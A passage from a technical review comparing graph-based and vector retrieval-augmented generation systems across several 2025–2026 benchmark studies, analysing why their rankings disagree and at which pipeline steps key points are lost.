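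Global search retrieved the most evidence on both corpora, but its answers had the lowest coverage. On the medical tasks, the text it retrieved supported 85% of the reference claims, while its answers contained 14% of the reference facts.

### Do the results support the claim that graphs excel?

Xiang and colleagues tested eleven graph-based set-ups, including both modes of GraphRAG. On summary questions about the novels, only HippoRAG covered more key points than reranked vector RAG. No graph-based set-up with a published score did so on the medical text. The paper concludes that graph-based systems have a clear advantage in complex reasoning, summary and creative tasks, but these coverage scores contradict that conclusion for summary questions.

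The claim has better support from a different score, answer accuracy:

answer accuracy = 0.75 × factual agreement + 0.25 × similarity of embeddings

Both parts compare the answer with a reference answer. Factual agreement is a form of F1, so it falls when the answer omits a statement in the reference or adds one that the reference lacks. Suppose the reference has five facts. A short answer that gives four of them and nothing else has an F1 of 8/9, or 0.89, by the usual formula. A long answer that gives all five and ten other statements has an F1 of 10/20, or 0.50. The long answer has higher coverage (100% to 80%) but lower accuracy, even if all ten extra statements are true and useful.

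On the novels' summary questions, the systems rank in nearly opposite orders on accuracy and coverage. GraphRAG's local search and HippoRAG 2 had the highest accuracy of the six systems in the tables, at 64% each, but the lowest coverage. HippoRAG, vector RAG and RAPTOR had the highest coverage and the lowest accuracy, between 47% and 51%. Someone who wants a brief answer close to the reference could reasonably prefer HippoRAG 2, though vector RAG or the original HippoRAG would do better for someone who wants every point.

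Even the accuracy advantage appears in only one corpus. On the medical summary questions, vector RAG scored 66%, higher than GraphRAG, RAPTOR and both versions of HippoRAG. FastGraphRAG was the only graph-based set-up that scored higher, at 68%.

The paper also claims that graphs gain an advantage in retrieving evidence as questions grow more complex. The results on the novels are consistent with this, since HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the evidence for complex reasoning questions and vector RAG retrieved 64%. But on the medical text, vector RAG retrieved 86% for the same kind of question, slightly more than HippoRAG's 84% and less than RAPTOR's 90%.

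### Most of the "summary" questions are narrow

The question about John Curgenven concerns one man in one book. The instructions for writing medical summary questions also call for facts about a single concept, such as all the methods for diagnosing one type of lung cancer. Such questions count as synthesis questions if the facts lie in different passages. But they are much narrower than questions about the main themes of a corpus, and they name the entity that a search should start from.

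The main comparison probably searched only one book at a time. HippoRAG 2's scores for the novels in the main table are identical to its scores for a single book of about 56,000 tokens in a separate experiment on corpus size. Five chunks from one book can easily include most passages about a minor character, so vector RAG had a good chance of finding them all.

The corpus-size experiment tested whether graphs help more as a collection grows. According to the paper, vector RAG's accuracy on complex reasoning fell from 58.6% with one book to 43.2% with all the novels (about 1.1 million tokens), while HippoRAG 2 stayed between 53% and 57%. However, all four of vector RAG's one-book scores match its medical scores to the second decimal place, so they look like a copying error. Vector RAG's score for the novels in the main table is 42.9%. If that is the correct starting point, its accuracy did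 not fall as the corpus grew, and the experiment gives no reason to expect graphs to help more with larger collections.

### Human-written summaries as the standard

Han and colleagues controlled more of the process. They split all documents into chunks of about 256 tokens, used one embedding model throughout and had each system retrieve its ten best items. They saved the retrieved text, then used a single script to have the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write every answer with the same prompt. Differences between the answers should therefore come from the retrieved text. However, the items varied in length, so some systems still gave the model more text than others.

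The reference answers were summaries written by people. SQuALITY and QMSum each ask about a single document, a story or a meeting. ODSum-story and ODSum-meeting require a search through many stories or meetings. The researchers compared the wording of each answer with the human summary using ROUGE-2, whose recall is:

ROUGE-2 recall = word pairs in the human summary that also occur in the answer / all word pairs in the human summary

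Word-pair overlap is only a rough measure of coverage. If a human summary says "the ground was unstable", an answer that says "the ground was soft" matches two of its three word pairs. An answer that says the soil could not bear a tram matches none, although it makes the same point. So even good summaries get low scores.

| ROUGE-2 recall | SQuALITY | QMSum | ODSum-story | ODSum-meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
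| Vector RAG | 8.74 | 3.80 | 8.44 | 6.43 |
| RAPTOR | 8.42 | 4.17 | 8.47 | 6.21 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 8.95 | 4.01 | 8.43 | 6.09 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 8.64 | 3.35 | 7.19 | 5.66 |
| GraphRAG, "global" search | 6.21 | 1.97 | 4.47 | 3.89 |

Vector RAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG 2 cover key points almost equally well. GraphRAG's local search does slightly worse on three of the four datasets, and its global search scores 29% to 48% below vector RAG on all four.

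This version of global search picks high-level summaries by their similarity to the question, so it has both the limited detail of such summaries and vector RAG's reliance on similarity. Its poor scores don't show how the original, exhaustive version would have done.

The measure also puts answers based on summaries at a disadvantage. Vector RAG and HippoRAG 2 give the answer model original passages, which Han and colleagues suggest are closer to the human summaries. Community summaries restate the source in the index model's words, so an answer based on them can make the same points with fewer matching word pairs. BERTScore is less sensitive to wording because it compares the meanings of words through their embeddings. Global search still scores lower than vector RAG on three of the datasets, but only by about two points. On SQuALITY, the order is reversed, with global search at 83.3 and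 vector RAG at 77.6.

The paper's ROUGE-2 precision and recall columns may be swapped. On QMSum, vector RAG's precision is listed as 21.5, nearly six times its recall. That would make the human summaries nearly six times as long as the answers, which seems unlikely. A swap would not change the main finding, because global search scores lowest of these five systems on both precision and recall in every dataset.

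Han and colleagues found that global search did better than vector RAG on two types of question in the MultiHop-RAG set. It correctly answered 64% of the questions that compare reports across several articles, against 58% for vector RAG, and 53% of the questions about the order of events, against 31%. But it identified only 19% of the questions that the corpus could not answer, while vector RAG identified 96%. High-level summaries seem to help a model connect distant documents, but also to make it more likely to answer when the evidence is missing.

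### Questions about a whole corpus

Zhou and colleagues compared answers to what they call abstract questions about five collections of 0.6 to 4.8 million tokens. They used Edge and colleagues' method to generate 125 questions for each collection with GPT-4o. These are the broadest questions in this section's comparisons. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair.

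Their global search keeps the original, exhaustive design. They did not test HippoRAG, which they consider unsuited to such questions. The table shows win rates for comprehensiveness on three of the collections. One of these, MultihopSum, uses the documents of a multi-hop question set.

| Comparison | Mix | MultihopSum | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG (global) against vector RAG | 70% | 78% | 61% |
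| RAPTOR against vector RAG | 42% | 50% | 68% |
| GraphRAG (global) against RAPTOR | 61% | 53% | 81% |
| GraphRAG (global) against LightRAG | 15% | 79% | 62% |

Global search beat vector RAG on all three collections. RAPTOR had a clear lead over vector RAG only on Agriculture; it tied with vector RAG on MultihopSum and lost to it by 42% to 58% on Mix. GraphRAG also lost to LightRAG on Mix, by 15% to 85%. The table therefore only partly supports the paper's conclusion that GraphRAG consistently ranks first, typically with RAPTOR second.

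Global search's win rates against vector RAG are broadly in line with those from 2024, despite different corpora and a much smaller answer model. They also share the weaknesses of the 2024 results, because the questions were written in the same way and the answers were given the same kind of score.

### Aggregation across four meetings

HippoRAG did not do well at collecting scattered facts about a named project in a small test by Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), although its graph connects the passages that mention the project. The test, reported in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, compared GraphRAG, HippoRAG and the researchers' own system, CAD-RAG, on automatic transcripts of four related meetings in which the same four people design a product. All three systems used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters as the answer model.

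Only five of the test's 32 questions require aggregation. An answer scored 2 if it listed every required item, 1 if it listed some of them and 0 if it was wrong. On these five, GraphRAG averaged 1.0 according to a language-model judge and 1.2 according to a human rater, so its typical list was incomplete. Both the judge and the rater gave CAD-RAG an average of 0.4 and HippoRAG 0.2, which for HippoRAG amounts to one partly correct answer out of five.

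GraphRAG's answers were also much longer, averaging 265 words over all 32 questions, compared with 84 for CAD-RAG and 9 for HippoRAG. Nine words are rarely enough to list several items, and many of HippoRAG's short answers were "None" because retrieval had failed.

Perez Tapia and colleagues attribute GraphRAG's lead to its summaries, which combine information before anyone asks a question. That may be right, but they ran local search, which also gives the model entity descriptions, relationships and original chunks. They also ran HippoRAG with a much smaller embedding model than its default and made each passage a single transcript segment from one speaker, so a few passages contained very little text. The test didn't include vector RAG or RAPTOR, so it can't show whether GraphRAG's summaries covered more than a good selection of ordinary chunks would have.

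### A second test on the medical questions

*RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) tests a new graph-based system of the same name on GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions. RAGU resembles GraphRAG but merges duplicate entities more thoroughly before it forms communities and writes summaries. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and a Gemini model scored them. The table shows the results when the researchers' own model, Meno-Lite, built each index.

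| System | Summary questions: accuracy | Summary questions: coverage | Creative tasks: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 23% | 51% | 4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 65% | 52% | 35% |
| RAGU | 64% | 71% | 57% |

RAGU and HippoRAG 2 had almost the same accuracy on summary questions, but RAGU's coverage was 19 percentage points higher. With about five facts per question, that is roughly one more fact per answer.

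Komarov and colleagues did not include vector RAG, RAPTOR or Microsoft's GraphRAG in this part of their study. Vector RAG's coverage of 79% in the original GraphRAG-Bench results is higher than RAGU's 71%, but the two studies used different judges. The scores that can be compared across the studies agree on summary questions but not on creative tasks. LightRAG's coverage of summary questions was 51% in both studies. On creative tasks, its coverage was 52% in the original study and 4% in the new one, while HippoRAG 2's was 52% and 35%. Creative scores evidently depend heavily on the set-up or the judge, so HippoRAG and RAPTOR's lead on the medical creative tasks in the original study is also less reliable.

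### Questions that need every piece of evidence

In *TopoGraphRAG-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid key points that are unnecessary or follow from the others. Their test has 2,024 questions about 201 long documents with text, tables and figures. To write a synthesis question, they picked an entity that appears in at least five places in a document, collected distinct facts from those places and had a language model look for a trend, contradiction or comparison among them. They then removed one piece of evidence at a time and kept only questions that needed at least three pieces.

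This procedure produced 708 synthesis questions, 267 of which rely on text alone. Most of the 708 need exactly three pieces of evidence, and none needs more than six. The necessity check makes these questions a stricter test of synthesis than GraphRAG-Bench's summary questions, but each one still centres on one entity in one document.

Li and colleagues measure step coverage, the share of required reasoning steps that an answer includes. Their overall scores combine the synthesis questions with 1,014 questions that require chaining two facts. GraphRAG covered 54% of the steps, HippoRAG 40% and LightRAG 60%. Two systems that can also index images, RAG-Anything and MegaRAG, covered 70% and 73%.

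These averages understate how well the text-based systems handle text, because two-thirds of all the test questions require a figure or table. They are more useful for comparing GraphRAG with HippoRAG, since both are text-based. GraphRAG led by 14 points in step coverage and had higher evidence recall, 58% to 44%. In GraphRAG-Bench, by contrast, HippoRAG covered more than GraphRAG on both corpora.

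### Why the rankings disagree

GraphRAG falls behind vector RAG in two of these studies and beats it in another. The studies differ in how broad their questions are, what they measure and which version of GraphRAG they run.

| Study | Typical question | Measure | GraphRAG mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | one character or medical concept | key points covered | local; global in the appendix | GraphRAG below vector RAG |
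| Han and colleagues | one person or event | wording shared with a human summary | local; summaries picked by similarity | GraphRAG mostly below vector RAG |
| Zhou and colleagues | themes of a whole collection | preference of a judge | global, reading every summary | GraphRAG above vector RAG |

GraphRAG's advantage over vector RAG most likely depends on the breadth of the question. It appears when the question concerns a whole collection, which is the case GraphRAG's community summaries were designed for. The choice of measure can't fully explain the advantage, because when Han and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 judge summaries that answered narrower questions, both preferred vector RAG to the global search they tested on comprehensiveness. The search mode can't fully explain it either, since both local and global search covered less than vector RAG on the novels in GraphRAG-Bench.

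It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from better coverage, because none of these studies used a list of key points to score the exhaustive global search's answers to questions about a whole collection. For such a test, someone would have to decide what a complete account of the collection's themes includes, which is much harder than listing what one character does in a novel.

HippoRAG's results vary even more. It has the highest coverage on the novels, but the lowest scores on aggregation in the meetings and on step coverage in the illustrated documents. Differences in implementation probably explain part of this. HippoRAG could retrieve 20 long passages on the novels, while each passage in the meetings was a fragment of conversation. The wording of the questions matters too. The summary questions about novels usually name a character, which gives HippoRAG a starting point for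 its walk through the graph. In TopoGraphRAG-Bench, more than half of the questions behind the step coverage score are two-fact questions, which are written to describe the linking entity indirectly instead of naming it.

For HippoRAG 2, the answer prompt may matter as much as the graph. Komarov and colleagues note that its default prompt produces terse answers. Xiang and colleagues used each system's default method of generating answers, and HippoRAG 2's coverage on the novels was 13 points lower than vector RAG's, even though it retrieved 9 points more of the evidence. When Han and colleagues generated all the answers with one script, HippoRAG 2's ROUGE-2 recall was within about a third of a point of vector RAG's on all four summary datasets. A longer answer format might therefore recover many of the key points that HippoRAG 2 seemed to miss in GraphRAG-Bench, without changing its index.

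## At which step do key points get lost?

A key point can get lost at five steps between the source text and the answer. The index model may not extract it, the grouping step may separate it from related facts, a summary may omit it, the search may miss it, and the answer model may leave it out. On synthesis questions, the largest measured loss comes after retrieval. For example, on GraphRAG-Bench's medical creative tasks, global search had 85% evidence recall, but its answers had only 14% coverage.

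Researchers have measured the earlier losses mostly on factual questions. Other losses follow from a system's design, but there are no figures on how often they occur.

| Step | Systems with this step | Questions on which researchers measured a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | GraphRAG, HippoRAG | factual |
| Grouping | GraphRAG, RAPTOR | factual (GraphRAG only) |
| Summarising | GraphRAG, RAPTOR | factual (GraphRAG only) |
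| Selection | all three | factual and synthesis |
| Generation | all three | factual and synthesis |

HippoRAG and RAPTOR keep the original passages in the index, so a point that a triple or a summary omits can still reach the answer. GraphRAG's global search doesn't retrieve the original passages, so it can't recover a point that its summaries omit.

### Extraction: facts that never enter the graph

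Han and colleagues checked how many correct answers to two sets of factual questions appeared as entities in a graph built from the source documents. They found 65.8% for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions, so about a third of the answers were missing before any search began. They extracted the graph's triples with GPT-4o mini and LlamaIndex, an open-source toolkit. GraphRAG and HippoRAG use different prompts, and GraphRAG asks the model to look again for missed entities, so they may miss fewer answers.

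Searching this graph lost further answers. The graph contained the answer to 65.8% of the HotpotQA questions, but when the system retrieved only triples, the retrieved text contained the answer to 39.2%. Out of 100 answers, roughly 34 never entered the graph and another 27 entered it but were not retrieved. Adding the source text behind each triple raised the 39.2% to 69.8%, which is higher than the graph's 65.8% because the passages contain facts that the model had not extracted. Vector RAG, which uses no graph, reached 88.6%.

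Tests by Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a graph is a poor replacement for the text. Three of the systems they tested give the answer model only entities and relationships. On ALCE, a set of 948 questions with full-sentence answers, these systems' answers contained 10%, 14% and 21% of the expected strings. Vector RAG's answers contained 34%. With no retrieval, the model's answers contained 15%, which is more than two of the three graph systems achieved.

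In the most detailed study of these steps, *Dissecting GraphRAG* (2026), Nishida, Munne and colleagues rebuilt GraphRAG's index in their own software and changed one part at a time. They used 1,500 biomedical abstracts and 4,051 Wikipedia articles in which people had already marked the entities and relations. Their program cuts the community reports into pieces of up to 100 tokens, retrieves the ten pieces most similar to the question and passes them to GPT-4o. Neither of Microsoft's search modes works this way, so the results apply more to GraphRAG's indexing than to its answering.

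The paper calls its questions factoid, but each has at least two correct answers. One asks which chemicals cause a certain heart defect, and the correct answers are sulfasalazine, aspirin and flumioxazin. These are aggregation questions in the sense used earlier, although each item is only a name. The score is answer recall, the share of correct names that appear in the generated answer.

| Source of the triples | Biomedical: relations found | Biomedical: extracted relations that were correct | Biomedical: answer recall | Wikipedia: answer recall |
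|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 100% | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Small models trained for the task | 70.2% | 66.0% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, shown three examples | 90.2% | 38.2% | 4.8% | 14.5% |

On the biomedical abstracts, GPT-4o mini found more of the relations than the small models, but its graph led to worse answers. More than 60% of the relations it extracted did not match the annotations. Wrong triples take up room in the reports and in the ten retrieved pieces, so they can displace correctly extracted facts.

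On Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini found only 18.7% of the annotated relations. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because the model could use relation types that the annotators had not. The reports retrieved from its graph held 5.6% of the needed triples, yet the answers named 14.5% of the correct entities. GPT-4o probably supplied some of those entities from its training.

Extraction errors are most likely to remove points that the corpus mentions only once. If the index model extracted each mention of a fact with a probability of 0.66, independently of the others, a fact in five chunks would enter the graph 99.5% of the time, because it would be lost only if all five attempts failed. A fact in one chunk would enter it 66% of the time. In the tram archive, the ground survey is therefore more likely to be lost than the cost overrun.

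### Grouping: related facts in separate communities

In the study by Nishida and colleagues, answer recall was below 20% even with perfect triples, so most of the loss came after triple extraction. Part of it came from how the program grouped entities. Replacing Leiden with a simpler rule, which makes a community of each entity and everything directly linked to it, raised answer recall from 11.7% to 33.5% on the biomedical abstracts and from 18.3% to 26.5% on Wikipedia.

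The paper attributes the gain to smaller communities, arguing that facts get lost in broader reports. On the biomedical graph, the simpler rule's communities averaged 4.9 entities and Leiden's averaged 9.6. But when the researchers varied Leiden's maximum community size from 5 to 20, using a better kind of report, answer recall stayed between 24% and 26%, so size alone doesn't convincingly explain the gain.

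Overlap between communities is a likelier explanation. Leiden puts each entity in one community, so the six diseases that a chemical causes may be split among several communities, with no single low-level report listing them all. Under the simpler rule, one report covers the chemical and all six diseases. A third of the questions ask for this kind of list, so the test favours the simpler rule. Splitting the diseases up should affect global search less, because a model reads every community's report and the program can combine the results.

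Leiden also makes random choices, so two runs on the same graph can produce different communities. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, argue that this is a serious problem for entity graphs because they are so sparse. In the graphs they built, entities had 2.9 to 4.4 links on average, and 55% to 60% of entities had just one. Moving one of these single-link entities to another community barely changes modularity, the score Leiden optimizes.

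They state this as a theorem. For a graph whose average number of links per node stays bounded as it grows, and in which a fixed share of nodes have at most d links:

number of partitions with modularity within ε of the best ≥ 2^(s/(d+1))

Here, s is the number of nodes with at most d links, and a partition is a way of dividing all the nodes into communities. With 600 single-link nodes, the formula gives at least 2^300 partitions. According to the theorem, this holds even when ε is on the order of 1 divided by the number of nodes.

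The proof shows only that many partitions have modularity within a constant distance of the best one, which is much weaker than showing that many are near-optimal. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and 1,500 links, where 600 nodes have one link each, the proof's bound on how much moving one such node lowers modularity is about 0.0017. But to reach 2^300 partitions, the proof has to allow up to 300 moves at once, and the bound on their combined effect is a drop of about 0.5. Modularity can't exceed 1, so a partition that scores 0.5 below the best is hardly near-optimal.

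The paper's experiment is better evidence. Hossain and Sarıyüce ran Leiden ten times with different random seeds on the graphs from three corpora. On the podcast transcripts, the largest community had anywhere from 780 to 1,069 entities. The communities as a whole were fairly stable, with an average agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. The retrieved entities were less so, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.73:

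Jaccard similarity = entities retrieved in both runs / entities retrieved in at least one run

If each run retrieves 100 entities, a similarity of 0.73 means that the two runs share about 84 of them, so rebuilding the index would replace about 16. The second run may recover a point that the first one missed, so the change isn't necessarily a loss. The experiment shows that coverage may depend on luck, but because it did not count key points, it doesn't show that Leiden lowers coverage on average.

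Some points may not belong to any community that the system reads. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the Leiden algorithm stops dividing some communities earlier than others. A community that stops at the third level has no counterpart at the fourth, so a system that reads only the fourth level misses it. Their paper, *ReTAG*, extends GraphRAG's global search and fixes this by copying each such community down to all lower levels.

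The podcast index had 786 communities at the fifth level and 787 at the sixth, so only one community can have split, and it split in two. The other 785 at the sixth level must be copies of fifth-level communities. Without the copies, a search at the sixth level would read only two community summaries. The 2024 GraphRAG paper describes levels that each cover the whole graph, so a faithful implementation should include the copies, but someone who writes their own could easily leave them out.

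GraphRAG can also lose isolated facts because, according to Hossain and Sarıyüce, it keeps only the largest connected part of the graph. If the surveying firm and the unstable ground are linked only to each other, they don't end up in any community. Hossain and Sarıyüce don't measure this loss separately, but they report that the Leiden communities at the two levels tested contained 66% to 73% of the source text, measured in tokens. Much of the remaining text may be small talk or repetition, so these figures don't show that about 30% of the key points were lost.

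### Summarising: what a report leaves out

To stay within its token limit, GraphRAG removes the least-connected entities first. The limit is 4,000 tokens in the version by Kim and colleagues, half the limit in the original experiments. This loss follows from the design, but neither paper reports how often it occurs.

The loss from writing the reports is easier to measure. Nishida and colleagues compared reports written by GPT-4o mini with reports a program produced by filling in a template. The template lists every entity in the community with its type and definition, then every relation, so these reports cannot omit a fact that is in the graph. The table shows answer recall with human-annotated triples.

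| Grouping | Biomedical: model's reports | Biomedical: template reports | Wikipedia: model's reports | Wikipedia: template reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden | 11.7% | 24.4% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Each entity with its neighbours | 33.5% | 56.7% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Each triple on its own | 24.7% | 28.6% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

With Leiden communities on the biomedical abstracts, more than half of the correct names were lost when a language model wrote the reports. The researchers found that the model's reports often omitted important facts or added irrelevant or unsupported ones. The templates were also much faster to produce, taking about four seconds to fill in for the Wikipedia communities, while GPT-4o mini needed almost ten hours.

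The advantage was much smaller on Wikipedia and nearly vanished with the neighbour rule. A bare list of names can also score well on these questions. A question about the main themes of a corpus requires connecting the facts, and a list of several thousand triples may work poorly for that. The result shows that model-written reports drop facts, but the size of the loss may differ for synthesis questions.

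Kim and colleagues give one example of such a loss, on a synthesis question about how sports events influence public health policy and how the news articles reflect this. The ordinary GraphRAG summary included the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention only in connection with antibiotic resistance and disease tracking. The final answer was therefore that the reports did not directly address the question. A summary in a second index, built specifically around sport, included the point that resistant infections can spread quickly in sports settings, and the answer from that index covered the influence of sport at some length.

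They conclude that the general summary had lost the detail. They may be right, but they don't show the source article. A model told to write about sport might have added the reference to sports settings itself, in which case the general summary lost nothing.

### Selection: points that the search passes over

RAPTOR ranks leaves and summaries by their similarity to the question, so, like vector RAG, it can miss a relevant passage that uses different vocabulary. On GraphRAG-Bench's creative tasks about novels, 41% of reference claims were missing from the text RAPTOR retrieved. That figure combines claims missing because RAPTOR retrieved the wrong nodes with claims missing because it retrieved a summary that omits them.

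GraphRAG's global search makes its selection later, when it uses helpfulness scores to decide which partial answers go into the final context window. This filter has a lot to remove, according to figures from Kim and colleagues, who had a language model judge which community summaries were relevant to each of their synthesis questions. At the lowest level, an average of 91 of 787 summaries were relevant for the podcasts (12%) and 39 of 3,129 for the news articles (1%).

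The news index has so few relevant summaries that most of the 39 would end up in different batches. If these batches produced 39 partial answers of 300 tokens each (an assumed length), the answers would total 11,700 tokens. The final window holds 4,000 tokens, enough for 13 of them. Any key point found only in the other 26 would be lost, even though a partial answer had included it.

One of their comparisons is consistent with such a loss. A version of the system that read only the 200 summaries that best matched the question beat a version that read all of them, about 2,100 on average. The judge preferred it on comprehensiveness in 75% of comparisons on the news articles at the lowest level. Reading less should not make an answer more comprehensive unless irrelevant material was crowding out relevant material at some step. But this result is a judge's preference, with the problems described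 earlier, and nobody counted the key points.

The filter may be especially likely to drop small communities. Hossain and Sarıyüce report that communities of two entities usually get low scores and often drop out of the final answer. They give no figures for this, and they describe only their own grouping method, in which nearly 45% of the communities had two members. Still, any method that groups entities by their links will tend to put a point that few documents mention in a small community.

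The original version of HippoRAG can lose a key point before its search begins if it fails to extract a name from the question. This extraction step caused nearly half of the errors that its developers examined on one multi-hop dataset. In the earlier tram example, missing the name Castle Hill left the ground survey tied with the contractor's company profile, so a system with room for only one more passage would have had an even chance of dropping the survey.

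Zhou and colleagues tested HippoRAG on ALCE, whose questions they class as requiring multi-hop reasoning and synthesis. Its answers contained 23% of the expected strings, compared with 34% for vector RAG, when both could retrieve four passages. On PopQA and MuSiQue, HippoRAG scored within one point of vector RAG. The ALCE result doesn't show whether the model missed names in the questions, the walk through the graph led to the wrong passages, or the graph lacked the right links. HippoRAG 2 no longer depends on extracting names, so it should avoid the first problem.

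### Generation: evidence that the model does not use

Comparing how often the retrieved text contained the answer with how well the system scored can separate retrieval failures from generation failures. Han and colleagues report both figures for HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the answer model.

| Text given to the model | Answer present in the text | F1 of the final answer | F1 points lost with the answer present, at least |
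|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 88.6% | 60.0 | 29 |
| GraphRAG, "global" search | 88.6% | 45.2 | 43 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 67.5% | 61.7 | 6 |
| Triples only | 39.2% | 25.0 | 14 |

The last column is the difference between the first two. A model that made perfect use of the text vector RAG retrieved would have scored at least 88.6, so vector RAG lost at least 29 points on questions where the retrieved text contained the answer. Failed retrieval accounts for at most 11 of its 40 missing points.

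The version of global search that picks summaries by similarity retrieved the answer as often as vector RAG but scored 15 points lower. A summary may contain the right name without the detail that identifies it as the answer. The name can also appear by chance in an unrelated sentence, which would make retrieval look better than it was. F1 also deducts points for extra words, so not all of the 43 points are errors.

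A model can also answer correctly when retrieval misses the exact answer. On Natural Questions, local search retrieved the exact answer for only 42% of the questions but scored 63.0. At least 21 of those points must come from questions where the retrieved text didn't contain the exact answer, presumably because the model could answer without the text or the text gave the answer in other words.

These are short factual questions, where the model has one thing to find. A synthesis answer gives it many more chances to leave something out. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues described earlier, an 8-billion-parameter model covered only 62% to 65% of the sub-questions, even though the passages it received answered all of them. This makes the experiment the cleanest measurement of this loss on synthesis questions. The passages were ordinary text, so the loss doesn't depend on a graph or on summaries.

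The fall from 85% to 14% in global search is harder to assign to one step. Between the summaries and the final answer, the model writes partial answers and the program filters them, and some of the evidence may have been lost there. The creative format probably also accounts for some of the loss.

A similar uncertainty affects the results of Nishida and colleagues. In one set-up on Wikipedia, the retrieved reports contained 74% of the needed triples, while the answers named 27% of the correct entities. But the program retrieved pieces of at most 100 tokens, and the researchers counted every triple in a report as retrieved if any piece of that report was. Many of the facts missing from the answers may therefore never have been in the text given to GPT-4o.

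### How the losses combine

Suppose GraphRAG indexes the tram archive, where a complete answer has 12 key points, and each step keeps the share of them shown here. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Step | Assumed share kept | Key points left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 80% | 9.6 |
| Grouping | 95% | 9.1 |
| Summarising | 75% | 6.8 |
| Selection | 80% | 5.5 |
| Generation | 80% | 4.4 |

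No step loses more than a quarter of the key points that reach it, but the final answer covers only 4.4 of the 12, or 36%. A perfect answer model would raise this to 5.5 points, or 46%.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate applies to the points that survived the previous steps. Published rates come from separate experiments on different questions, so multiplying them assumes that a point's chance of surviving one step is unrelated to its chance of surviving the others.

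That assumption is wrong in at least two ways, with opposite effects on coverage. First, the same points tend to be at risk at every step. The ground survey appears in only one document, so the index model has one chance to extract it. It has few links, so it is the last to be included when a summary has limited room, and it probably sits in a small community that scores poorly. A point that several steps would drop can be lost only once. In the extreme case, where the losses at every step fall on the same few points, coverage in the illustration would equal the lowest rate, 75%, or 9 of the 12 points.

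Second, a poor result at one step can make later steps worse. In tests by Nishida and colleagues, the best set-up had an answer recall of 56.7% on the biomedical abstracts. Recall fell to 28.0% when they switched only the extraction to GPT-4o mini, to 24.4% when they switched only the grouping to Leiden, and to 33.5% when they switched only the reports to GPT-4o mini. These are 49%, 43% and 59% of the original recall, so if the losses were independent, making all three changes together would leave about 7.1%. The observed recall was 4.8%. On Wikipedia, the same calculation gives 18.0%, and the observed recall was 14.5%.

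Wrong triples may explain part of the difference. A template copies them into a report one by one, whereas a language model may base a whole finding on them and leave out correct facts to make room. The most damaging single change was the switch to Leiden on the biomedical abstracts, but on Wikipedia it was the switch to GPT-4o mini's triples. A team that wants to recover missing points therefore has to measure the losses on its own documents.

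## How much do the results depend on the language model?

GraphRAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG can use one language model to build the index and another to write the answers. In tests that changed one model at a time, a better index model raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by about 4 points, but only when the answer model was large. On synthesis questions, changing the index model has made little difference so far.

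The choice of index model also greatly affects cost. Komarov and colleagues give OpenAI's June 2026 prices as $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini. At those prices, the 115.5 million input tokens that GraphRAG needed for the MuSiQue corpus would cost about $289 with GPT-4o and $17 with GPT-4o mini.

### Multi-hop questions: two index models and two answer models

Han and colleagues built GraphRAG's index for the MultiHop-RAG set twice, once with GPT-4o mini and once with GPT-4o. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 then used local search to answer the same 2,556 questions. All four models date from 2024. The table shows the share of correct answers.

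| Answer model | Vector RAG | GraphRAG, index by GPT-4o mini | GraphRAG, index by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.0% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 65.8% | 71.2% | 75.1% |

The better index model lowered the score by 0.3 points (seven questions) with the 8B answer model, but raised it by 3.9 points (100 questions) with the 70B answer model.

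GraphRAG's lead over vector RAG ranged from 1.7 to 9.3 points, even with the same documents, questions and search method. GraphRAG also gave the answer model more text than vector RAG did, so the graph may not account for the whole lead.

This table shows how many points each score changed, by question type, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as the index model, which helps explain the pattern.

| Question type | With the 8B answer model | With the 70B answer model |
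|---|---|---|
| Identify something from several reports | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Compare reports | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Put events in order | −0.9 | +9.4 |
| Unanswerable from the corpus | −9.6 | −7.6 |

With the better index model, both answer models got worse at recognising unanswerable questions. The scores imply that there are 301 of these. On the other 2,255 questions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.5% with the 8B answer model and from 68.8% to 74.3% with the 70B model. The 8B model's losses on unanswerable questions cancelled its small gain on the rest.

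Some of the gain may come from answering more often. Comparison questions usually have yes-or-no answers, and questions about order have answers like "before" or "after", so guessing would get about half of them right. Vector RAG scored only 26% to 31% on questions about order, probably because it often replied that it lacked the information. GraphRAG with the GPT-4o mini index scored 49% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Only the 70B model with the GPT-4o index did clearly better, at 58%.

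The small model also benefited less when Han and colleagues combined the text that vector RAG and GraphRAG retrieved, using the GPT-4o mini index. Compared with GraphRAG alone, the combined text raised the 70B model's accuracy by 6.4 points, to 77.6%, but lowered the 8B model's by 0.8 points, to 68.2%. The 8B model improved on all three types of answerable question, but its score on unanswerable ones fell from 80% to 50%. The researchers attribute this to the small model's difficulty with long inputs.

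Changing the answer model can also change which system scores highest. With GPT-4o mini building the graphs, HippoRAG 2 led on MultiHop-RAG when the 8B model answered (70.3%, against 69.0% for GraphRAG's local search), but local search led when the 70B model answered (71.2% to 69.9%). On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 led with both models, but its F1 advantage over vector RAG shrank from 3.0 points with the 8B model to 1.1 with the 70B model.

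### Summaries of stories and meetings

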